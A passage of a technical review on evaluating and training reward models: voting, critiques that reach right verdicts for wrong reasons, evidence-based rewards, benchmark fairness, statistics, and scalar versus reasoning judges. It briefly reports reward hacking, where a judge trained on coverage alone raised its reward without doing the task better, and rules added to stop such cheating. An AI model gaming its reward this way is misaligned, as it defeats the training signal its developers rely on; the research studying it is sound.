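Taking a majority vote over several judgements reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones. If each judgement of a pair independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the majority is right only 16% of the time. A test set contains pairs of both kinds, so voting usually improves overall accuracy only modestly.

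| Judge | Test | One judgement | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8 billion | PPE | 59.8 | 61.3 (32 votes) |
| J1, 70 billion | PPE | 69.6 | 70.4 (32 votes) |
| RRM, 7 billion | RewardBench | 82.2 | 84.8 (16 votes) |
| RRM, 32 billion | RewardBench | 91.2 | 91.9 (16 votes) |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Average of four test scores | 69.9 | 70.6 (8 votes), 71.0 (32 votes) |
| DeepSeek-GRM with filtered votes | Average of four test scores | 69.9 | 72.0 (8 votes), 72.8 (32 votes) |

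Liu, Wang and colleagues report a larger gain for DeepSeek-GRM, 3.1 points with 32 votes, because they compare against a single randomly sampled judgement, which scores 67.9. The baseline in the table is the model's score when it always picks the most probable next token, which takes the same compute and scores 69.9.

Filtering the votes helped more than adding votes. The researchers trained a scalar model to predict whether a critique had led to the right answer, then counted only the half of the critiques it rated highest. Eight filtered votes did better than 32 unfiltered ones. The filter has to be generally accurate but not perfect, since keeping 8 or 16 of the 32 critiques gave nearly the same result, while keeping only the top-rated one gave a score of 71.5.

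*Reward Reasoning Model* shows how quickly the returns shrink. Its judges chose the best of eight solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They used either a knockout tournament, where each comparison eliminates one solution, or a round robin, where every solution is compared with every other and the results give each a chess-style rating.

| Method | Judgements per problem | Correct, 7-billion judge | Correct, 32-billion judge |
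|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, eight votes per match | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Round robin, eight votes per match | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

The method that used the most judgements used 32 times as many as the one that used the fewest, and was about half a point more accurate. In the method that used the fewest, the larger judge was 1.8 points more accurate than the smaller one.

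Votes can run in parallel, so they need not add much waiting time. Chen, Li and colleagues similarly note that a policy in training can write its next batch of responses while the judge works on the current one. Neither arrangement reduces the total computation.

### Right verdicts from wrong reasoning

Reinforcement learning on verdicts can reinforce bad reasoning, because a judge choosing between two responses is right half the time by guessing. Each lucky guess earns the full reward, and training then makes the analysis that came before it more probable. The problem is mostly absent in mathematics, where a model that reasons badly will seldom arrive at the right number.

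*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge described both responses as factually correct and picked the right one because it was better structured. The human annotator had picked the same response because the other contained historical errors.

To measure how often judges reach a correct verdict with a flawed critique, the researchers used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. A language model compared the main points of each judge's critique with the human explanation. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. For mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

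These percentages depend on what counts as flawed. A critique that gives a valid reason the annotator didn't mention fails the comparison. Wang and colleagues checked the method against 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. With the best language model, the method matched 45 of their labels. When they asked the same model directly whether each critique was sound, it matched only 36. This supports the method, but 49 is a small sample.

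A showcase example in the RM-R1 paper has the same problem. Two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without imitation prefers the longer list, while RM-R1 gives accuracy the most weight and picks the other response, which matches the label. But part of RM-R1's reasoning is wrong, because it counts "vision loss" as an error in the longer list, and damage to the retina is a well-known complication of the disease.

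One partial remedy is to make random guesses less likely to earn a reward, though this doesn't check the analysis itself. J1 requires the model to judge a pair correctly in both orders, which cuts the chance of earning a reward by guessing from a half to a quarter. Ranking longer lists has a similar effect, since a random guess at the best of eight responses is right one time in eight.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

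Wang and colleagues add a bonus for critiques that match the human annotator's explanation. A correct verdict earns 1, plus the bonus if the critique's main points overlap enough with the annotator's, while a wrong verdict earns nothing. The overlap measure counts how many of the annotator's points the critique covers and how many of the critique's points are relevant. Rewarding coverage alone tended to lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

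In tests with two judges, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, the bonus began to improve verdicts after about 70 training steps, and the improvement lasted for the rest of the run. The training and test pairs both came from HelpSteer3, but the researchers also report better results on several other benchmarks.

Few datasets include written explanations, because they are expensive to collect. The researchers therefore used the pairs that have explanations to train a second model to predict the combined reward, and applied it to pairs with only a verdict. They kept updating this model during training, since the judge's critiques change as the judge learns. They report that this worked about as well as having human explanations for all the pairs.

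*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards the reasons, but prescribes what the analysis must contain. The judge lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as length or decorative formatting. It then turns the material differences into a rubric, compares the responses on each criterion, and gives a verdict.

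A large language model wrote the examples for imitation, working in separate stages. It wrote the rubric after seeing only the prompt and the list of differences, not the responses, so that it could not invent criteria to justify a choice it had already made. The researchers kept an example only if its verdict matched the original label. They then used the material differences and criteria in these examples as reference evidence for reinforcement learning.

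The reward is the share of reference evidence that the judge's analysis matches, or zero if the verdict is wrong. For example, if the reference has four points and the judge fully matches two and half matches a third, a correct verdict earns 2.5/4, or 0.63. Two rules prevent cheating. Each claim can match only one reference point, so a vague claim can't earn credit for several. The judge also gets no credit for claims beyond the number of reference points, so it gains nothing by listing more.

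The researchers tested these choices on an 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column shows how often the judge reached a correct verdict without matching evidence.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then verdict and evidence rewards added together | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% |
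| Then the full reward, without the limit on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% |
| Then the full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding the verdict alone nearly doubled how often the judge reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. On pairs from HelpSteer3, this rate also rose, from 10.8% to 22.5%, but with the full reward it was 4.6%. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed an average of eight differences per pair instead of three.

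The figures for wrong reasons are biased towards the full reward, because language models wrote both its training evidence and the evidence in the HelpSteer3 test. Accuracy is a more independent measure. The full reward was more accurate than the verdict-only reward by 4.3 points on RM-Bench, 2.6 on HelpSteer3 and 0.7 on RewardBench. J1's two nearly identical runs differed enough that the RM-Bench gap is only suggestive, and repeated runs would be needed to establish it.

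The paper also describes its judge as better than all open-source reward models, but this is true only of the models in its own table. Its 8-billion-parameter judge averages 81.1 on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Based on figures in the RM-R1 paper, RM-R1 models with 32 billion parameters average 85 to 87, and the small scalar Skywork model, which generates no text, averages 81.3.

### Reasoning only where it helps

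Some designs try to keep part of the benefit of an analysis with less computation or a more convenient output. Critique-out-Loud (CLoud), from the first section, uses a scalar head to turn its critique into a number that developers can use like any other scalar reward.

Liu, Wang and colleagues built their own version of CLoud to compare with DeepSeek-GRM. It averaged 68.7, almost the same as their plain scalar model's 68.6. It scored more than five points higher than the scalar model on RMB, but four points lower on questions with checkable answers. Averaging the scores from eight critiques added only 0.3 points. The critiques differed considerably between samples, but the scalar head gave nearly the same score each time. A version tuned by CLoud's developers might do better.

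Fast-Slow Thinking RM instead uses written reasoning only when a comparison needs it. The DirectJudge results suggest that this could raise scores. If the 32-billion-parameter DirectJudge handled both chat categories on RewardBench and the RRM handled safety and reasoning, the average would be 92.6, compared with 91.2 for the RRM alone, and the chat comparisons would need no written reasoning. However, this calculation assigns the categories using known test results, whereas a real system would have to identify which comparisons need reasoning before doing any.

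## Testing reward models so that the comparison is fair

A fair comparison of two methods requires the same training data, the same backbone and the same amount of computation per judgement. In many of the comparisons so far, the methods differed in backbone or computation.

### A protocol for comparing two methods

1. Build both reward models from the same backbone and train them on the same prompts, responses and labels.
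2. Spend the same effort on tuning each method, and choose its settings on separate validation data.
3. State how much computation training and each judgement took, and what help came from stronger models.
4. Keep whole tasks, whole users and whole response sources out of the training data.
5. Show each pair to a pairwise judge in both orders, and say how ties count.
6. Report the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test prompts and from repeated training runs.

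The first two steps can matter more than the choice of method. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models with the same loss and data on seven backbones of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the benchmark scores ranged from 64.9 to 73.3. With one backbone and one dataset, changing only the learning rate and the number of passes through the data moved the score from 49.8 to 63.5. A team that tunes its own method carefully but runs the rival method at default settings could therefore find a large gap between two equally good methods.

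Researchers need to report how much computation each method uses, because a judge that votes over 32 analyses of 500 tokens each generates 16,000 tokens for one pair, while a scalar model generates none. They can report accuracy at several compute budgets, or compare the judge with a scalar model whose backbone is large enough to use as much computation.

Holding out random pairs makes the test too easy. With the wine-stain ranking, a random split could put A against B in the training data and A against C in the test, so the model would already have trained on response A, that prompt and that annotator's taste. It also matters to hold out whole response sources. Hong and colleagues' reward model was less accurate at ranking responses from new language models. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models favour responses from their own backbone. On 977 prompts with responses from eight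 language models, Llama-based reward models ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Qwen and Tulu. A test whose best responses mostly come from one family of models will therefore favour reward models from that family.

### How large a gap has to be

A model that is right on 75% of 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.014,$$

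or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 72.3% to 77.7%. If two models take separate tests of this size, the gap between them has a standard error of 1.9 points, so it needs to be about 3.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Testing both models on the same pairs is more precise, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't help distinguish the models. If d is the share of pairs that exactly one model gets right, the standard error of a small gap is roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, a gap must be about 2.0 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level if d = 10%, and about 2.8 points if d = 20%. Detecting a one-point gap at that level when d = 20% takes about 7,700 pairs. Many published gaps of one or two points are therefore too small to show which method is better.

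A benchmark's overall score can also be less precise than its total size suggests. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, but its overall score is an unweighted average of six domain scores. The two smallest domains contain only 262 prompts between them, or 14% of the total, yet they determine a third of the score. For the leading model, the standard error is about 1.1 points on the overall score and 3.7 points on the 160 instruction-following prompts alone.

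None of these figures includes the variation between training runs. Malik and colleagues list two reward models with the same backbone, data, learning rate and number of passes that score 72.9 and 71.9. Researchers who train several versions and report the best one also bias its score upward, unless they retest it on new prompts.

### From pairs to the best of several responses

Accuracy on pairs overstates how useful a reward model is for best-of-N. Suppose one of four responses is correct and the model is right on 70% of pairs. To pick the correct response, the model has to rank it above each of the other three. If its errors were independent, it would do so 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time, not far above the 25% for a random pick.

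A scalar model uses the same score for the correct response in all three comparisons. When that score is too low, the model tends to get several comparisons wrong on the same prompt, so its errors fall on fewer prompts than if they were independent. If all scores are normally distributed with the same variance, a model with 70% pair accuracy picks the one correct response out of four 47% of the time, and out of 16 only 19% of the time. Without such assumptions, 70% pair accuracy is consistent with a best-of-four result anywhere from 10%, if no prompt has more than one error, to 70%, if every prompt with an error has all three. A team that plans to use best-of-N should therefore test with lists as long as those it will use.

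### What the main benchmarks measure

The benchmarks differ mainly in who or what decided which response is better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses responses with known errors. PPE, introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), uses users' votes and answer keys. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) and RMB (2024) rely mostly on language models as judges.

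| Benchmark | Material | Source of the labels | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts in six domains | Automatic checks, AI judges, manual checks | Pick the best of four |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts in four domains | Known errors, unit tests, answer keys | Pairs |
| RMB | Real users' prompts, 49 kinds of request | AI judge | Pairs and longer lists |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038 votes by 6,120 people | Users | Pairs |
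| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | Answer keys and tests | Pairs, or best of up to 32 |
| Long-form RewardBench | Nearly 1,600 prompts in five areas | AI judges; answer keys for reasoning | Best of four; pairs for reasoning |

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is unlikely to have trained on them. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which response was accurate, which removed about 30% of the candidates. In the instruction-following domain, a program checks rules such as avoiding the letter u. The wrong responses in the "focus" domain answer a slightly different question. The "ties" domain has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap larger than the spread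 among the right answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score in the 2025 paper, at 84.1.

In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, right and wrong, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. In one chat example, the wrong response differs by a single word, "entanglement" for "superposition". Each response comes in three versions (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), and pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the comparisons where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The leader in October 2024, an earlier Skywork model, averaged 70.1% but scored only 46.6% on hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. The nine comparisons for a prompt share their content, so treating all of the benchmark's comparisons, about 12,000, as independent would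 make the standard error up to three times too small.

**RMB and PPE.** RMB measures agreement with an AI judge, so a reward model that shares the judge's biases may score well without predicting human preferences better. PPE's human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous language models. Individual votes are noisy, and style affects them. On hard prompts, a baseline that favours longer responses agreed with 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than a reward model with 340 billion parameters (59.3%). The best single scalar model in 2024 reached 66.6%. On PPE's correctness pairs, the length baseline fell to 46%. Those pairs come from one language model's 32 attempts at a question, much like the responses a policy produces during training. Frick and colleagues dropped most questions where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the attempts were correct.

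Long-form RewardBench uses responses that average about 3,000 tokens. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the responses, then Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the chosen response beat three others. The chosen responses are longer on average in all five areas and often come from stronger language models, so a reward model could score higher by recognising length or the source model. The four leading models in the 2026 paper scored between 74.4 and 74.9, a range smaller than the standard error of about 1.1.

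Huang and colleagues also tested pairs of responses 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long. They inserted a false or harmful statement into one response and a harmless counterpart at the same place in the other, and varied that place across pairs. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, and it missed errors in the middle most often. A scalar Skywork model handled longer responses better, but it detected errors best near the end.

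Their results also show why a paper has to state its rule for ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6% when it chose from the whole list, but 40.8% when it rated each response separately, because any tie between the preferred response and another counted as an error. RewardBench 2 gives partial credit for a shared top rating and reports each model's score from whichever of the two modes works better for it.

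A competing model's score may also be wrong if it is copied from another paper. *Long-form RewardBench* lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 74.5 on RewardBench 2, almost ten points below the score in the RewardBench 2 paper. Most of the other scores it repeats match closely. Rerunning the model would show which figure is right.

### How well the scores predict results in use

There is fairly good evidence that RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The responses came from an early version of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model. Malik and colleagues chose this weak policy because stronger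 ones gave so many correct responses that choosing among them was a poor test of the reward model. The correlation may therefore be lower for a strong policy.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 column uses the seven tests above, so its figures are not comparable with those in the PPO column.

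| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three built from Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three low scorers built from Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

The three reward models built from Llama Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and were best at choosing among 16 responses, yet they barely improved the Tulu policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in later training, so even a fairly small mismatch between reward model and policy mattered. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO also did worse than those whose prompts matched.

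Among the nine matched models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the PPO result. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. When the three low scorers are excluded, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across the remaining 14 models is −0.72, because the highest scorers were mismatched. The benchmark did identify reward models that were too poor to use. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's family, rather than download the finished model.

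The original RM-Bench and PPE experiments were much smaller. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained using them and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07). Their summary describes this correlation as strong, but it is weak evidence because it comes from so few reward models.

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose the training pairs for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, then collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting policies in September 2024. The policies' scores imply that people would prefer the best one to the worst in about 56% of comparisons. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model. The best measures in PPE, their benchmark, correlated at 0.77 with these results, while the original RewardBench correlated negatively. With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers chose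 it from many combinations of measures and domains. They also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak spot.

Two papers question the use of accuracy more generally. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions whether accuracy on a fixed set of pairs reliably predicts how well a policy will do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) disputes the assumption that every disagreement with the true reward does harm, since errors vary in how they affect training. For example, misranking two responses that the policy never writes lowers accuracy without affecting training.

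### Testing where models disagree

Two good reward models agree on most test pairs, so labelling those pairs reveals little about which model is better. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) label only the pairs on which two models differ most. They rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then compare the models' gaps between the two responses' scores. If one model prefers the first response by 0.6 and the other prefers the second by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9. For every two reward models, a language model judges the ten pairs with the largest discrepancies, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.

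With ten reward models, this took 450 judgements, compared with 10,000 for labelling every pair in the pool. The ranking stayed stable over five repetitions with different prompts. On 200 of the selected pairs, the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the majority of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

This January 2026 ranking almost reverses some earlier results. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the RewardBench 2 leader, came last and agreed with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6% agreement. But it had the lowest accuracy in PPE's table of human votes on hard prompts, and it was used to train one of the policies that failed to beat their starting model.

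The rescaling may explain part of this reversal. A single extreme score widens a model's range, so rescaling shrinks the gaps between its other scores. The selection then mostly finds pairs on which the opponent has its largest gaps, and those are also the pairs the opponent is most likely to get right. Luo and colleagues varied the number of pairs, the judge and the prompts, but not the rescaling. Until someone tests how the rescaling affects the results, the method is better suited to finding examples of failure than to ranking models.

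Such examples could also serve as training data. Luo and colleagues further trained a reward model on 4,500 of them and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9. However, the six domain scores their table lists for the model after this training average 58.0, a gain of only 1.2 points.

### Testing under perturbation

The *reWordBench* tests in the first section counted how often rewording changed a reward model's verdict. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far the model's confidence in the better response falls, which can reveal a weakness before any verdict changes. It computes the Bradley–Terry probability for each pair before and after a perturbation and takes the difference. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the differences. To test whether chance could explain the drop, the method randomly flips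 the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the one observed.

Five of the ten perturbations alter the prompt, for example with typing errors or a meaningless web link. The other five alter the responses, for example by translating them or replacing words with synonyms. Testing 26 reward models this way takes 260 tests on each subset of RM-Bench, and about 13 of them would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The method therefore corrects for multiple tests.

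On the chat questions, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and adding a web link to the prompt lowered it for 13. Models were generally less affected on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. A model can have a small drop and still be inaccurate. Tulu 2 DPO 13B had no significant drop on the chat questions but averaged only 63.8% on RM-Bench in 2024. Confidence can't fall much if it was low to begin with, so the audit has to be paired with an accuracy test.

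Zang and colleagues also checked whether the audit predicts training results. They took five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and used each to train one policy on clean data and one on perturbed data. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The higher a reward model's risk, the less often its perturbed policy won, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely, and the training prompts came from the same benchmark as the audit. Each perturbed policy was also compared only with the clean policy from the same reward model, so the experiment measures how well training withstands noise but doesn't show which reward model trains the best policy.

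## How the families compare on unseen tasks

The closest controlled comparison of scalar and reasoning reward models comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*. They trained a scalar model, a reasoning model and two hybrids from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the same 43,201 examples. The scalar model did better than the reasoning model on data similar to the training data, but worse on one of two outside benchmarks.

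### Four models from one backbone

The examples came from five public datasets covering general requests, mathematics, science and code, safety, and pairs designed to mislead judges. Each has two to eight responses with a known ranking. The researchers first dropped the 40% of examples that small models could rank most easily from surface features, since those examples might teach a reward model to rely on such features. They filtered the test examples the same way.

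The scalar model scores one response at a time and learned with the Plackett–Luce loss. The reasoning model reads all the responses together, then writes a rubric, an evaluation of each response and a score from 0 to 10 for each. It learned by reinforcement learning, with Kendall's τ as its reward:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

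A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and random rankings average 0. If a model ranked the four wine-stain responses B, A, C, D, it would get five of the six pairs right, so τ would be (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The researchers used a variant that adjusts for ties.

Each hybrid has two parts, both copies of the backbone. A generator writes the same kind of analysis as the reasoning model, and a scalar part reads the prompt, the responses and the analysis and outputs a number for each response. In the multitask hybrid, the parts have separate training objectives. The generator's reward is Kendall's τ for the scores it writes, while the scalar part is trained with the Plackett–Luce loss. In LatentRM, the proposed hybrid, both parts share the same objective.

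### How LatentRM trains its reasoning

1. The generator writes eight analyses of the same prompt and responses.
2. The scalar part reads each analysis and scores every response. It computes each score from its hidden state just before the place where the generator wrote its own score for that response.
3. The Plackett–Luce formula turns these numbers into a probability for the correct ranking.
4. Training adjusts the scalar part to raise that probability.
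5. The generator's reward for an analysis is the logarithm of the same probability, minus the average over the eight analyses. Training makes the analyses with above-average rewards more probable.

If x is the prompt with its responses, z an analysis and y the correct ranking, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)\big],$$

where θ stands for the generator's weights and φ for the scalar part's. The analysis is a latent (unobserved) variable because the data contain rankings but no analyses. Training has to find out which analyses help.

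Suppose the scalar part scores the better response in a pair higher after each of two analyses, by 2.0 after the first and by 0.5 after the second. The correct ranking then has a probability of 0.88 after the first analysis and 0.62 after the second, with logarithms of −0.13 and −0.47. Subtracting their average gives +0.17 for the first analysis and −0.17 for the second. If the generator's written scores were also in the right order both times, the two analyses would get the same reward under Kendall's τ, whereas LatentRM gives a higher reward to the one that gave the scalar part stronger evidence.

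The scalar part does more than copy the written scores. When those scores ranked the responses wrongly, LatentRM's scalar part often ranked them correctly, and did so more often than the multitask hybrid's.

### Familiar data and outside benchmarks

| Model | Familiar data (τ) | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone as a judge, without reward training | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
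| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Reasoning | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Multitask hybrid | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Ignoring ties, the τ values correspond to about 84% of pairs ordered correctly for the scalar model and 79% for the reasoning model. The reasoning model scored 5.6 points higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench but slightly lower on PPE Correctness, where the untrained judge beat both.

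The untrained judge also beat the scalar model on RM-Bench, so part of reasoning's advantage there comes from abilities the backbone had before any training on preference data. Reinforcement learning then raised the judge's RM-Bench score by 3.5 points but lowered its PPE score by 3.2, with losses in all five subjects.

The results by task explain why the two benchmarks disagree.

| Task | Scalar | Reasoning | LatentRM |
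|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 71.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 71.9% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| RM-Bench, code | 65.0% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 94.8% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| PPE, competition mathematics | 76.1% | 85.6% | 92.7% |
| PPE, academic subjects | 71.0% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| PPE, graduate-level science | 58.4% | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| PPE, code | 59.5% | 50.0% | 61.6% |
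| PPE, instruction-following | 64.1% | 52.3% | 55.4% |

Mathematics accounts for almost nine tenths of the reasoning model's lead on RM-Bench. On PPE, losses on code and instruction-following cancelled out its gain in mathematics, and on code it did no better than guessing. The reasoning model was also less easily misled by style than the scalar model. It scored 75.9% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, against 61.6% for the scalar model, while the two were within a point on the easy ones.

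The reasoning model both wrote an analysis and saw all the responses together, so these gaps don't show how much each difference contributed. For PPE, the researchers merged the five pairs for each prompt into one list, so the reasoning model could compare up to ten attempts at a question. Merging RM-Bench's pairs in the same way would put differently styled versions of the same answer side by side, which might help a model look past style. Testing a reasoning model that saw one response at a time would have separated the two effects.

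Comparing the reasoning model with the multitask hybrid shows how much results depend on how a model turns its analysis into scores. Both models take the whole list as input, and their generators are trained with the same reward. The hybrid's added scalar part raised τ from 0.588 to 0.706 and PPE accuracy by 7.9 points, but RM-Bench accuracy by only 0.4 points. The reasoning model's poor PPE result therefore doesn't mean that its analyses were useless. However, the scalar part also doubles the number of parameters, which may explain some of the gain.

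The evidence for LatentRM's own training method is weaker. It beat the multitask hybrid by 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE, but each model was trained only once, so chance could explain both gaps.

Lee, Bai and colleagues also used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO for 100 steps. Another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, then compared the policies' responses, with a correction for length.

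| Opponent of LatentRM's policy | LatentRM's win rate |
|---|---|
| The policy before training | 56.9% |
| Policy trained with the scalar model | 58.5% |
| Policy trained with the multitask hybrid | 52.0% |
| Policy trained with the reasoning model | 51.5% |

The comparison used about 1,000 prompts, so its standard error is about 1.6 points and the last two results could be due to chance. LatentRM's policy beat the scalar model's policy at least as often as it beat the untrained one, so training with the scalar model's rewards apparently brought little or no improvement. The prompts came from the reward models' own five datasets, so this experiment tests how the models perform on familiar tasks as the policy changes.

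### Fourteen subjects with answer keys

A larger study avoids two of these weaknesses. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares verifiers, which are reward models that predict whether a solution is correct, so its labels record correctness rather than preference. The scalar and generative verifiers share a 14-billion-parameter backbone and both judge one solution at a time. The main results average five training runs.

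The training questions were multiple-choice and covered 14 subjects, including law, history, health and physics. Llama 3.1 8B wrote all the training solutions. The generative verifier writes an analysis and then judges whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten analyses. The table shows how often each method found the right answer when five language models each wrote 16 solutions per question.

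| Author of the solutions | One random solution | Most common answer | Scalar verifier's choice | Generative verifier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 40.4% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.0% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3% | 57.5% | 64.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.4% | 55.0% | 61.9% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 76.0% |

The generative verifier was 2 to 5 points better than the scalar verifier on solutions from every model, including the four models whose solutions neither verifier had trained on. Its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, the lead was 0.8 points with two solutions and 5.0 points with 16. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote them, the scalar verifier did slightly worse with 16 solutions than with eight, and hardly better than taking the most common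 answer.

The generative verifier outperformed the scalar one on all three datasets that were not part of their training: graduate-level science questions, medical exam questions and legal exam questions.

Reasoning may explain only part of the generative verifier's advantage. The generative verifier learned from about 172,000 analyses by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. The researchers kept only analyses whose verdict matched the answer key. The scalar verifier learned from about 84,000 solutions labelled correct or incorrect. An analysis contains more information than a label, so the generative verifier also absorbed some of QwQ's knowledge. This may help explain why it lost little accuracy when trained on a single subject, while the scalar verifier lost a lot.

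The generative verifier also used far more computation, taking 0.057 seconds per solution against 0.0005, or 114 times as long.

A generative verifier that judged every step of a solution did worse. On Llama 3.1 8B's solutions, it found the right answer 64.3% of the time, slightly less often than the scalar verifier. Such a verifier rejects a solution at the first step it considers wrong, so it has more chances to make a mistake on long solutions. If it wrongly rejected 2% of correct steps, it would accept 82% of correct ten-step solutions but only 55% of correct 30-step ones. It also tends to reject solutions that contain an error and later correct it. Such solutions made up 15% of the cases in a mathematics test. Lee, Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For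 verifiers that judge the solution as a whole, the error has an upper limit that doesn't depend on length.

The training data for the verifier that judged each step were also a problem. The filter kept a solution only if the verdict on every step matched the label from another language model. It kept only 28% of solutions, compared with 51% for the verifier that gave one overall verdict, and it removed long solutions most often.

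### Do small models benefit from reasoning?

Both studies used backbones that were already good at reasoning. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looked at a wider range of models and concluded that reasoning brings clear gains only above 14 billion parameters. Its tables give mixed support for this. The five models in the table below have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the last two columns break down the RM-Bench results.

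| Model | Type | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench | Mathematics | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 92.5 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 60.6 | 46.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Scalar | 82.8 | 68.3 | 65.9 | 60.2 | 40.2 |
| RM-R1, from Qwen 2.5 | Reasoning | 85.2 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 59.7 |
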